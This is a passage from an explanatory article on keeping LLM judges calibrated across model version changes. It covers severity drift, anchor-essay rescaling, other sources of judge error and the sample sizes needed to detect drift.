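| **Has the order changed?** | The two versions' rankings differ more than reruns of either version do | Grade everything again, or keep the old judge |
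| **Have the scores only shifted?** | More than 10% of proposals cross the pass mark | Adjust the scores using the fixed set |

When they applied the rule to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it called for an adjustment. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed for 12.5% of the 48 proposals in the fixed set. The fixed set revealed the right kind of problem but underestimated its size, since the versions disagreed on 33% of a larger pool before the adjustment and 19% after it.

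Educational testing has long faced the same problem, because human examiners differ in severity and drift over time. Testing specialists therefore calibrate each examiner like a measuring instrument. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this approach to 12 language models grading 2,377 school essays. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national exam, the models' severity differed by up to 219 points, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores. All five changes of model version shifted severity, by as much as 133 points.

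Sunkavalli recommends pinning the model version, regrading a set of anchor essays on a schedule, and converting new scores to the old scale before mixing the two. With human-scored anchors, this conversion reduced a false 133-point decline in a group's average to 0.1 points, though the models still disagreed about individual essays. One model also became unavailable during the study, so a developer should grade the anchor essays with the old judge while it is still accessible.

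Several other changes can alter the error rates:

- **The search tool or source text.** A new search engine, or a lower limit on how much of a page the judge reads, can hide the passage that supports a claim.
- **The model being graded.** Labels from before training may overstate the judge's flaw-catch rate on the trained model's answers.
- **The questions.** A judge certified on city transport may do worse on medicine or in another language.
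- **The surrounding program.** Grading several checks in one call, changing the combination rule or splitting claims differently can change verdicts without any edit to the rubric.

Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge, such as when a provider updates a model under the same name. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell whether a shift in scores comes from the judge or from the system it grades. The study simulated changes in the judge by replacing it with a smaller model in one test and giving the original model a stricter scoring prompt in another. Regrading stored answers helps to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system, because the stored answers can't have changed.

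The number of stored answers determines what such a check can detect. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to catch four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000. Under McNemar's test, if all the changed verdicts move in the same direction, at least six must change for the result to be significant. That is 30% of a set of 20 sound answers but 3% of a set of 200.
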